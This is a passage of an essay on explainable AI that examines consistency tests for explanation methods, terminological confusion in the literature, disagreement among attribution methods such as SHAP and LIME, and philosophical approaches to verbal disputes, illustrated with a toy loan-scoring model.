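Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, use the goals of explanations to decide when two methods ought to agree. Researchers usually have no independent record of why a deep network produced an output, so they can't check an explanation against the right answer. Schuster and Boge propose checking for consistency. Different methods with the same goal should give matching explanations of the same case. For a single case z, they write this requirement as

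d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

where X(z) and X̂(z) are the two explanations, φ converts one into a form comparable with the other, d measures how far apart they are, and ε is the difference that people will tolerate in that context. Different cases should also normally receive different explanations, since methods that agree about everything may be ignoring the model. Each method should meet similar conditions on its own, giving similar explanations for similar cases and distinct ones for distinct cases. Schuster and Boge don't claim that consistency proves an explanation correct.

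They say comparing a global SHAP explanation with a local LIME explanation would make no sense because the two have different goals. But they treat SHAP and LIME as comparable when both explain a single decision, and they count the frequent disagreements between the two methods as failures. For the refused applicant, the methods give different results, although each is correct about what it measures. "Explaining this decision" is too broad a goal for the test, which should compare only methods that answer the same question about the decision.

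The requirement for distinct explanations can also rule out a method whose explanations are accurate. Suppose the bank switched to the simpler formula x1 − 2·x2. A local surrogate would then give everyone the same weights, +1 for income and −2 for debt. Someone with an income of 3 and an average debt would score 3, and someone with an average income and a debt of 3 would score −6. The method would fail the test because it gave such different cases the same explanation, even though the weights were exactly right for both. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions for particular cases or regions, but this exception would have to cover every pair of applicants.

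### Starting from the goal

If an explanation's purpose matters so much, perhaps people should settle the purpose first and then ask whether they need an explanation at all. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) challenges the widespread agreement that machine learning has an important "black box problem". According to Erasmus and colleagues, she thinks the search for definitions of interpretability is misguided because it turns every problem with opaque systems into a problem of making them more transparent. Buijsman replies to her on each of the goals she considers.

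One goal of explanations is to justify relying on a model. Krishnan points to *reliabilism*, a family of theories in epistemology that count a belief as justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. If the model predicts repayment well, the bank could then be justified in believing its predictions without an explanation. Buijsman replies that a generally reliable model can still be wrong about unusual individuals. He expects Krishnan to answer that other tools can detect unusual cases. He agrees, but says these tools don't show whether the model handles such cases sensibly.

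The loan model supports him here. If incomes followed a bell curve, only about 2% of applicants would have an income above 2, so the odd rule would hardly affect the model's overall accuracy. A detection tool might flag an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 5. It wouldn't show that the model gives her a score of 8, or that she would have scored only 3 with an average debt.

Another goal is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan argues that people can do most of this by examining outcomes and training data, and calls interpretability "one tool among many". Buijsman largely agrees but adds that these checks may miss some problems. Krishnan's position comes closest to Yao's here, since Yao lists the removal of bias from datasets among the methods for expectation-explanations. However, Yao considers this part of explainable AI, while Krishnan offers it as an alternative to interpretability.

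People may also want an explanation when a model disagrees with a human expert. Krishnan thinks it helps to know which indicators each used, and that people can find this out by testing the model and studying its training data, without following its calculations. If the expert and the model reach the same conclusion from different indicators, each independently supports the other. Buijsman objects that this isn't enough when they use the same indicators and reach different conclusions. Suppose a loan officer would approve an applicant the model refused. She and the model both considered income and debt, so a list of indicators can't show which of them is mistaken. Two officers who disagreed in this way would ask for each other's reasons.

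According to Buijsman, Krishnan accepts that interpretability might be needed for some scientific uses and for winning the public's trust. Buijsman adds other possible goals, including contesting decisions, holding people accountable and finding faults in a model. He argues that Krishnan's substitutes can't do everything that reasons can, but he doesn't claim to have proved that any of these goals requires an explanation.

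Erasmus and colleagues find it compelling that there are other remedies for opacity, but deny that this is a reason to stop trying to define interpretability, especially when people confuse it with explainability. Krishnan's comparison gives them some support, because she needs at least a rough idea of what interpretability is to say that a check on outcomes can replace it.

One can start from the goal without giving up on interpretability. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity in medical machine learning as a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to make sure that models generalise and to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He then compares explanation methods, reliabilism and interpretable models as remedies. Buijsman would also weigh the stakes of each use. Mistaken diagnoses can kill patients, which strengthens the case for explanations that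 help people assign responsibility and improve after a mistake, even if the model might lose some accuracy. He considers credit scoring serious, but less so, and thinks the balance may differ there.

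## What inconsistent terms do to the comparison of research

Researchers can make little use of even a well-chosen test of an explanation if they can't find the paper that reports it or can't tell what the test measured. Many authors blame such problems on loose terms. Clinciu and Hastie say interchangeable use of the words is causing confusion, and Zhong says varying meanings make explanation methods harder to formulate, compare and evaluate. None of them measured these effects, and Clinciu and Hastie left an empirical analysis of papers to future work.

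Inconsistent terms could do harm when researchers search for earlier work, when they report a measurement under an ambiguous name, and when they try to combine several results. The evidence for harm differs a good deal among these three cases.

### Finding earlier work

The most direct evidence comes from researchers who tried to review the field. Markus and colleagues decided against a systematic review because they felt that "ill-defined terminology in the field of explainable AI prevented a focused search strategy". In a systematic review, researchers fix their search words in advance and account for every paper they find. Markus and colleagues instead searched for "explainability" or "interpretability" alongside phrases such as "machine learning", then followed up references and citations.

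Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) used a broader search in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as equivalent so as not to exclude work over terminology. They searched paper titles from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. Removing workshop papers and tutorials left 494. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a model, so they had to read and discard the other 133, more than a quarter.

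Nauta and colleagues mention that people sometimes use "intelligibility" for the same idea, but they didn't search for it. Their search therefore missed *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the pneumonia paper by Caruana and colleagues. It appeared in 2015 at KDD, one of the twelve conferences, but no word in its title begins with any of the three stems. One missing paper hardly affects percentages based on hundreds, but anyone who used the same search to look for additive models could miss one of the best-known papers about them.

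A search on one term can miss many relevant papers. *Multiplex coupling* (2026), a statistical study of publications and their references, searched the Scopus database for journal articles with "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable AI" or "XAI" in the title. It found 3,628 articles from 2015 to 2025. They divide mainly by model type and explanation technique, with themes such as heat maps of brain scans and Shapley values in fraud detection. The search terms included no form of "interpret", so the study can't show whether papers that prefer that word form a separate group.

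*Position* surveyed papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and added "interpretability" and "interpretable" to its search words to catch research such as mechanistic interpretability. Of the 617 papers it analysed, 19% were about mechanistic interpretability and 31% about explanations in terms of concepts. Someone who searched only for "explainable" could have missed many of these, though *Position* doesn't report how many papers each word found. The two collections also differ because one consists of journal articles, many of them about medicine and other applications, and the other of conference papers on machine learning.

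Researchers who can't find each other's work may repeat it. Saphra and Wiegreffe reported complaints that mechanistic researchers were reinventing earlier work on language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly says that mechanistic research appeared mostly on blogs and forums, and that researchers in natural language processing were largely unaware of it. It also says that academics haven't widely adopted the word "mechanistic", whereas Barez and colleagues say that scattered communities have increasingly converged on it. These are informed impressions, not counts of citations or repeated results. They make it likely that the groups worked separately, but they give little reason to think that a shared word would have brought them together, because a search of conference proceedings wouldn't have found a blog post whatever words it used.

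*Mechanist* (2026) tries to solve the problem without asking anyone to change their vocabulary. It notes that papers on closely related mechanisms often use different terms, and that academic databases leave out some relevant blogs. It uses a language model to label each document by what it studies, the setting and the method of analysis, so that others can search by those labels whatever terms the document uses. This works only if the model recognises the same mechanism under different names.

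Reviewers also divide the literature on purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), for example, excludes methods that only change a black box's inputs and observe its outputs, so readers wouldn't expect it to cover LIME even if all researchers used the same terms.

### What papers test when they claim interpretability

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed people from industry and academia and asked them what the terms mean. In 10 of the 15 interviews, interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. A reader who uses the word this way may misread a paper that claims to improve interpretability, because the paper may have tested something quite different.

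Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. *Correctness* is how faithful the explanation is to the model. *Output-completeness*, which includes what most authors call fidelity, is how far the explanation accounts for the model's outputs. *Compactness* is how short it is. *Coherence*, which other authors call plausibility, is how well it fits what people already know and believe.

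Correctness and coherence can conflict. Suppose the bank tells an applicant with an income of 3 that more debt would lower her score. This sounds sensible but is false because of the model's odd rule. If researchers asked loan officers to choose the more reasonable explanation, this one or the true one, they would probably choose the false one, and the researchers might report that it was more interpretable.

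Nauta and colleagues examined how 312 papers evaluated the new methods they introduced. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked right. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%. Only 23% of the user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, involved experts in the relevant field. Of the papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 tested exactly one of the twelve properties, often coherence. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

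Those figures describe research up to 2020. In *Position*'s sample from 2023 and 2024, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a much lower figure for evaluations with people, 0.7% (128 of 18,254 papers).

The figures of 22%, 11% and 0.7% were produced in different ways, so they don't show a decline. Nauta and colleagues read papers from selected conferences. *Position* used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about each paper. In a check of only 25 papers, the model's answers matched the researchers' own 88% of the time. The 0.7% comes from a search of the 18,254 papers for terms such as "user experiments", which picked out 253 for closer inspection. That search could have missed a paper that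 described its participants in other words. Inconsistent terms may therefore have distorted this count too, though these terms are names for experiments, not the five disputed words.

It is less clear whether better definitions would improve evaluation. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers on the field's open problems and found two reasons for the lack of standard tests. Researchers haven't agreed on definitions, and in most cases there is no *ground truth*, meaning an independent record of why the model produced its output. They describe the lack of ground truth as the biggest challenge for rigorous evaluation. Even if researchers agreed on what "faithful" means, they would have no such record to check an explanation of an unreadable network's decision against. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners that *Position* also reports, 44% said they didn't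 know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, describe other obstacles to comparison. Researchers who propose a method usually choose how to measure its success, and some measures work for only one type of method, such as feature attribution. Existing measures also fit different philosophical theories of explanation. Sovrano and Vitali's own measure scores how well a text answers basic questions about its subject, such as why, how and what if. They hold that something can explain well without being true, so a detailed but false letter to the refused applicant could score higher than a short, correct one. Erasmus and colleagues, who require explanations to be true, couldn't accept such a score as a measure of explanation. Renaming the score would make the difference clearer but wouldn't settle which theory is right.

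### Clear models and missed mistakes

The choice of test matters because tests of interpretability don't all give the same answer, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated apartment prices in New York City with the help of a linear model. Participants saw either the model's weights (the "clear" version) or a black box, and the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

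In the first experiment, 1,250 people each considered twelve apartments. Those given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although their estimates would have been more accurate, on average, if they had followed them exactly.

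The last two apartments were unusual. One had three bathrooms and only one bedroom. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and those with the clear model no longer did worse. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again did worse at correcting its mistakes, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably distracted people from the apartment. This fits the results, although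 they tested only laypeople, one linear model and one kind of task. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* later found a similar gap between easy explanations and good performance.

If one team had measured only how well people predicted the model's output, and another only how well they caught its mistakes, the first would have reported that the clear two-feature model was more interpretable and the second that it was less so. Their papers would seem to contradict each other until each named the test it used, so an ambiguous word could mislead people who compare results. But it took an experiment to discover that people who can predict a model's output can't necessarily catch its errors, and researchers with perfectly clear definitions could still have assumed otherwise.

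Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that users' behaviour should define what is interpretable. They treat interpretability as a *latent* property, which researchers can't measure directly. Researchers can instead change what influences it, such as the number of features, and observe its effects, such as how well people predict the model's output.

The experiments show that the model's function alone doesn't determine these effects, because people behaved differently when the same function was presented differently. They don't directly show that the effects depend on the user, because the researchers randomly assigned people from one population to the groups. Testing that would require giving the same model, in the same form, to different kinds of people. The researchers' own experience offers an informal comparison. They used the visible weights to work out which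 apartments the model would misprice, and say that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the $350,000 weight therefore helped the researchers find the mistake but made participants less likely to correct it.

Lou and colleagues use "interpretable" for a property of an equation, which they can check by counting its plus signs whoever reads it, so no experiment on readers could refute them. But whether an equation's form helps someone also depends on that person. The experiments show that a simple form helps people predict what a model will do but doesn't guarantee that they will notice its errors. This also casts some doubt on the idea that interpretability is a single latent property. If a change improves one ability and damages another, researchers learn more by reporting the two effects separately than by asking whether interpretability went up or down.

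### When explanation methods disagree

Combining results is hardest when two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees considered two methods to disagree if they picked out different features as most important, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs. All but one said that the numbers the methods assigned to features weren't directly comparable.

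Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement and used them to compare six attribution methods. They used eight models in all, with data on criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the news classifier, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, agreed closely when the features were patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

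The loan model shows how much of this can happen without any error. The *gradient* is the rate at which the score changes with each feature. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the applicant. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients on the way from a baseline, here the average applicant, and multiplies them by the distance. For the refused applicant, with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.5, the six methods give:

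| Method | What the number measures | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change at this applicant | +2.5 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad | Average rate of change close to her | +2.5 | −1 |
| LIME | Weight in the bank's local surrogate | +2.5 | −1 |
| Gradient × Input | Rate of change times her figure | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the gap from the average applicant, moving both figures together | +1.75 | −2.25 |
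| KernelSHAP | Share of the same gap, switching in one figure at a time | +1.75 | −2.25 |

Four methods rank income first and two rank debt first. How much the methods disagree depends on the measure used. LIME and KernelSHAP identify the same two features as important and give them the same signs, but they rank them in opposite order, so their rank correlation is −1.

The data scientists knew that the numbers measured different things but still expected the rankings to match. The rankings can differ even for a model that anyone can read. If the bank scored people by x1 − 2·x2, where x1 is income and x2 is debt, the weights would be +1 and −2, so debt would rank first. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 0.5, the Shapley values would be +3 and −1, so income would rank first. This may be part of the reason why Krishna and colleagues found disagreement even for logistic regression,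 whose weights can be read directly. They also found strong agreement between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, and between Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but strong disagreement between methods from different pairs. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure rates of change, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients multiply such rates by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

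Opposite signs don't prove an error either, since the Shapley value for debt can be negative even where more debt would raise the score. One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This is a judgement about plausibility, and it doesn't show which explanation is true of the model.

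Shared terms would therefore not have made the six methods produce the same numbers or rankings. With precise labels, people could have seen that some of the disagreements weren't contradictions. But Krishna and colleagues also suggest that, as models become more complex, the methods may approximate the models badly in different ways. If two methods are meant to answer the same question about a network and give different answers, at least one is wrong, and labelling them precisely wouldn't show which one.

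In their second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations of the same prediction, with a short summary of each method and links to the original papers. In 68% of responses, participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the researchers, 86% of responses showed that people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement. The summaries may not have explained how the questions the methods answer differ, so this isn't a fair test of precise labels, but it suggests that naming and briefly describing the methods isn't enough to help people resolve such disagreements.

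*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a technical remedy, which is to train the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This may be convenient for people who have to use several methods, but the agreement comes from changing the model, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### Telling the causes apart

Experiments can also fail when the terms are clear. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) examines a common method for finding out what a language model's internal representation of a word contains. Researchers train a second, simpler model to predict human-supplied properties of the word, such as being an animal, from the list of numbers that represents it. If the predictions are good, they conclude that the language model has learned those properties.

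Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the procedure with shuffled properties. On one dataset, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.10, while random numbers scored only 0.01. They exaggerate in describing the shuffled scores as nearly as good as the originals, but 0.10 is still far too high for properties that no longer belong to the right words. Part of the original score therefore came from the structure of the dataset. The researchers discovered this because they included a control, and they could not have discovered it by defining "interpretability" more carefully.

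An extension of Krishna and colleagues' second study could separate the possible causes of disagreement. Data scientists would again compare pairs of explanations. Half of the data scientists would see only the names of the methods, and the other half would also see the exact question each method answers. Some explanations would be of a neural network, and others of a readable model, such as the loan formula, for which the researchers could work out the right answers. The two explanations in a pair would sometimes answer the same question and sometimes different ones.

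If people stopped reporting false contradictions once they had the exact questions, unclear descriptions would be to blame. If they could then choose correctly between conflicting explanations of the readable model by checking them against the formula, but could not choose correctly between explanations of the network, the remaining problem would be missing ground truth. If a method gave the wrong answer to the question it is meant to answer about the readable model, the method would be at fault. Nauta and colleagues list this last kind of test, the *white box check*, among existing ways to evaluate explanations.

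Researchers could study published claims in a similar way. They would collect pairs of papers that appear to disagree about whether something improves interpretability, replace the word in each with a description of what the paper tested, and ask readers who hadn't seen the originals whether the claims still conflicted. The proportion of conflicts that disappeared would estimate the share that came from the word alone.

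The harm to literature searches would be the easiest to measure. Reviewers already read hundreds of papers to decide which are relevant, so they would only have to record which search terms found each one and count the relevant papers that a search for "explainable" or "interpretable" alone would have missed.

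## Whether functional distinctions can replace the debate over terms

Replacing "interpretability" with a description of what each paper tested is an example of what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the *method of elimination*. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), he recommends it for disputes of all kinds. The people arguing stop using the word that may be causing the trouble and try to say what they still disagree about. If they can, they disagree at least partly about the world. Otherwise, the dispute was probably *verbal*, meaning that it arose only because they disagreed about what a word means.

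### Removing a word or improving it

Chalmers takes his first example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

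When two people define X differently, Chalmers gives each definition its own name, X1 and X2, and asks whether they still disagree about anything stated in the new terms. He adds that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on who is arguing. Two people arguing over "The man went round the squirrel" may have only a verbal dispute if they agree about how the man moved, while two others may disagree about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse.

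People can also agree on a term while meaning different things by it. Yao quotes Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter as saying that many people agree that explainable AI is important, but "very few stop to check what they are agreeing to".

Rudolf Carnap preferred *explication*, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose. Pluto's reclassification shows how his approach differs from Chalmers's. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto. Chalmers considers the dispute plainly verbal, since it is hard to find anything about Pluto itself that the two sides disagreed on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats the definition as a successful explication, because it is much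 clearer than the old usage and keeps a good deal of it. Both descriptions fit, since the vote produced a more useful definition but no discovery about Pluto.

Carnap's work on confirmation shows how much harm a word with two meanings can do. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis. Hempel had found that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together implied that every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, the absurd result comes from confusing two concepts. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H *absolutely* if it makes H likely enough to pass some threshold t:

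P(H | E) > t

It confirms H *incrementally* if it makes H more likely than before:

P(H | E) > P(H)

If a missed payment raises the chance that a borrower will default from 2% to 10%, it confirms the default incrementally, but not absolutely unless the threshold is very low. Some of the assumptions were about incremental confirmation and others about absolute confirmation, and the absurd conclusion followed only when people mixed the two.

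"Interpretable" can mislead people in the same way. Someone might say that a model is interpretable if people can predict its outputs, and that people catch the mistakes of interpretable models. Together, these claims imply that people who can predict a model's outputs will catch its mistakes, but the experiments with apartment prices showed that they may not.

### Three disputes without their words

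Raj says that a model can be explainable but not interpretable, while the physicists Gambhir and colleagues say that in general it can't. Chalmers would have them replace both terms with their definitions. Raj would then say that people can sometimes give understandable reasons for a network's individual outputs even when nobody can state its general procedure. The physicists would say that nobody can connect a model's workings to knowledge of its subject before identifying some of those workings. Each side could accept the other's claim.

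Raj and the physicists need not disagree about whether an explanation has to connect with knowledge of the subject, though this difference looked more substantial. The physicists say that what people need from a model depends on their goal. For example, a fast substitute for a known simulation can be a black box if it reproduces the simulation accurately. Raj has no reason to deny this, or to deny that a scientist announcing a discovery needs to connect it to existing theory.

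Raj and the physicists could still argue about whose definitions match common usage, since both claim to follow it. A survey could answer that, but they would learn nothing about networks from it. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, says the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. Raj and the physicists would lose little by doing so, especially since the physicists leave open whether their definitions are good.

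The physics paper does contain a claim that would pass the test. Gambhir and colleagues conjecture that if a model appears to have scientific or predictive value, something about it must be explainable or partly interpretable. In other words, whenever a model predicts well, people could work out at least roughly how some of its behaviour arises, or relate some of it to what they know. The conjecture could be false, but its truth doesn't depend on Raj's definitions.

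Rudin has already taken the first step of Chalmers's test, because she wants people to call approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations". Even if the defenders of post-hoc methods accepted her term, they and Rudin could still disagree about whether a bank can safely rely on a summary that sometimes differs from the model it summarizes, in which case their dispute is not just about the word.

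For the loan model, the local surrogate's error is an applicant's difference in income from the refused applicant times their difference in debt. If both differences are within half a standard deviation, the error can't exceed 0.25, so whenever the surrogate gives a score above 0.25 or below −0.25, the bank knows that the model would reach the same decision. If applicants are spread evenly across this range of income and debt, that covers 80% of them, and the bank can run the model for the other 20%. The surrogate gets the decision wrong for just under 2% of all applicants in the range, all of them in that 20%.

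Rudin warned that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. Here they can tell which ones might be wrong, because they know how large the error can be. People seldom know this for a real network, and when they don't, her warning applies in full. So the two sides still have to settle the factual question of when people know enough about an approximation's errors to rely on it. They may also disagree about how many errors are acceptable, since a mistake about a prison sentence does more harm than one about a loan.

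The argument over COMPAS also passes the test, because people can still disagree, without using the word "explanation", about whether a defendant's score would change if only his recorded race were different. Someone with access to the program could find out.

Chalmers also recommends his method for clarifying a single claim. DARPA's announcement of its programme included a graph of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Rudin objects that nobody made the graph from data and that neither axis has a scale. If DARPA couldn't use the word "explainability", it would have to say what the explainability axis measures. That could be the number of terms in the model, since Rudin notes that people can handle only about seven things at once. Researchers could then check whether models with at most seven terms predict less well than deep networks, which may be true for photographs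 but not for loans.

Páez's dispute with Erasmus and colleagues needs more care. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal, because philosophers usually choose their words carefully. Still, much of this dispute disappears if both sides stop using the word "explanation". They could agree that the network's weights, with the rules for combining them, determine the refusal, that no applicant could take them in, and that a short surrogate misdescribes the model somewhere. Páez's doubt about verifying the weights would remain, but that is a question of fact.

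They would still disagree about whether an account has to be true to give people understanding. Erasmus and colleagues say that people need an explanation to understand something, and that explanations have to be true. Páez thinks people can gain understanding from a false surrogate. The word "understanding" might now be causing the same trouble that "explanation" did, so the test should remove it too and compare what people can do with each kind of account.

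Suppose the refused applicant receives the surrogate's claim that each unit of debt lowers her score by 1, without being told when the claim holds. Another applicant with the same figures receives the true statement that, at an income of 1, the score is 1 minus the debt. Both will correctly work out how much less debt they would have needed to be approved. Then both get a raise to an income of 2, where the model gives everyone a score of 2 regardless of debt. The first applicant may pay off debt to improve her score, which won't change it. The second hasn't been told how the model scores applicants at her new income, so she has a reason to ask the bank.

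A false account can be as useful as a true one within its limits, but worse outside them. A true but narrow account doesn't cover every case, and people may guess about the rest, so it won't necessarily do better than a false one. Experiments could show which kind of account leads to more mistakes in a given task.

They couldn't show whether the bank owes the applicant a true account even if a false one would do her no harm. People might agree on every other fact and still disagree about this, and Chalmers wouldn't call their dispute verbal. He thinks a few words, possibly including "ought", are so basic that people can't restate disagreements involving them in other terms. He calls such disagreements *bedrock* disputes and thinks they are rare, so the defenders of a favourite definition of "interpretable" can't simply claim to be having one.

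### Putting jobs in place of definitions

Chalmers thinks people should spend less time asking questions such as "What is belief?" and more time asking what roles they want belief to play and which states can play them. Yao takes this approach to explanation by distinguishing four types. Carnap would also have allowed people to replace one vague concept with several exact ones for different purposes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no replacement can be the "correct" one.

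The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in which this works perfectly. Mathematicians use *ordered pairs*, in which it matters which item comes first. All they require is that

(x, y) = (z, w) only if x = z and y = w

Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition of an ordered pair as the set {{x}, {x, y}} meets this condition. Any other definition that meets it will also do, so nobody has to argue about what an ordered pair really is. Yao's types have no conditions this exact, which causes most of the difficulties in using them.

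Peter Strawson objected more generally to Carnap's method, arguing that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many of these problems came from vague words, so people lose nothing when the problems disappear. His reply works well for the question "Are neural networks explainable?", which splits into several questions that people can answer separately. It would be a poor reply to an applicant who asks why the bank refused her, because her problem doesn't come from vague words. She still needs an answer, and sorting by function into the four types is useful only if it helps the bank give her one.

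Yao lists Shapley values only under diagnostic methods, although people can use the same numbers for other purposes. The refused applicant's values are correct as a diagnosis, but suppose the bank prints them in her letter. She might reason that her 1.5 units of debt lowered her score by 2.25 points, or 1.5 points per unit, so she could gain the half point she needs by owing a third of a unit less. That would reduce her debt to about 1.17 units, but her score would then be −0.17 and the bank would refuse her again.

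The values would also mislead an auditor who wanted to know when debt starts to help applicants, because the value for debt can be negative even where extra debt raises the score.

So SHAP doesn't belong to one type. Gambhir and colleagues similarly say that many tools fall under both of their categories, depending on how people use them. Yao can reply that the types classify requests, not methods. The same numbers passed the engineer's test but failed the applicant's and the auditor's, which people would have missed if they had asked only whether SHAP provides explanations. On this reading, the methods Yao lists under each type are only suggestions, and researchers can't claim that a method meets a type of request just because it is listed there.

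Gambhir and colleagues also suggest asking in advance whether Shapley values would inform any decision and, if they wouldn't, reconsidering whether they are needed.

Answering a single request can also take more than one type of explanation. Yao says holding people accountable for an error requires both a diagnostic explanation of what went wrong in the model and a role-explanation of how people were using it. Users who want to know how far to trust a system need explications and expectation-explanations.

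### When the old words return

Yao's definitions still contain the words they were meant to clarify. An explication has to make an output "understandable", the methods for expectation-explanations include "interpretable models", and Yao concludes that people still need "transparency" into the workings of models. Two researchers could therefore agree on the four types and still disagree about what these words mean within one of them. Chalmers expects this, because people have to describe roles in words too. He recommends repeating the test until the parties reach words they use in the same way.

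For explanations, those words could describe tasks and error rates. The bank could require that nine out of ten refused applicants, after reading the letter, can pick from a list the changes to their finances that would have led to approval. It could also require that the rule it gives an auditor predict the wrong decision for no more than 2% of applicants in a stated range. Neither requirement uses the disputed terms, and people who define "understandable" differently could agree on whether the bank had met each one.

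They might disagree about whether these were the right tasks. Someone who thinks that understanding a decision includes knowing how to challenge it would also want to test applicants on that. This disagreement would be more useful than one about the word, because each side could say what the other's test leaves out.

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024; English translation March 2026), Demichelis doubts that anyone can remove the ambiguity completely. He takes "explainability" to promise the unambiguous account that mathematics provides. Opaque statistical systems can't provide one, so he thinks people should speak only of "interpretability".

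Demichelis cites a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which mapmakers draw an empire at full size and later generations find the map useless. An explanation also has to leave things out to be useful. He also cites Quine's example of a linguist who sees someone point to a rabbit and say "gavagai", and who can't tell whether the word refers to the rabbit, its ears or its position. Similarly, an image classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow came to treat snow as the sign of a wolf. From Ludwig Wittgenstein he draws on the point that people have to interpret a rule before they can apply it, and if they use another rule to do that, they have to interpret that one too. Demichelis concludes that nobody can state the rule by which a network applies a word such as "cat", because the network learned from examples and not from rules.

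Much of this depends on a demanding definition of explainability. Few researchers who use the word promise freedom from all ambiguity. An account can also be partial but exact, as when the bank says that at an income of 1 the score is 1 minus the debt. Demichelis could answer that this describes the calculation but not what the model has learned to treat as a good risk. That omission is serious for a network that classifies photographs, which may output "wolf" in response to snow. It matters less for the loan formula, which uses only income and debt.

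His argument about rules also applies to tests of understanding, since somebody has to decide whether an applicant's answer is right. But people who disagree about what "understandable" means may still agree that she ticked the correct box. Demichelis himself says that you have to talk to people to find out whether they have understood. He then says that only their own sense of having understood counts as evidence. That is hard to accept after the experiment in which people playing lenders became less sure of their understanding once they had to examine it.

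Demichelis thinks companies must attempt interpretation despite its limits, because AI systems can discriminate against people who already suffer injustice. He warns that highly theoretical discussions can conceal bad faith or laziness.

### Whose question comes first

Sorting requests by function doesn't settle which the bank should answer first. Yao cites a survey by Langer and colleagues of what different groups want from explanations. Developers want to verify and improve a system, and users want to find it usable and trustworthy. The organisations that deploy it want to comply with the law and have people accept the system. The people it affects want fairness, and regulators want to hold someone accountable.

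These aims can compete. The bank may have enough money to test its letters on applicants or to investigate the rule about high incomes, but not both. Testing the letters would help the people it refuses, while investigating the rule might reveal that it is lending to people who won't repay. Interests can also conflict directly. Rudin points out that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if an interpretable model replaced its product, so it has a reason to resist the disclosure that a regulator wants.

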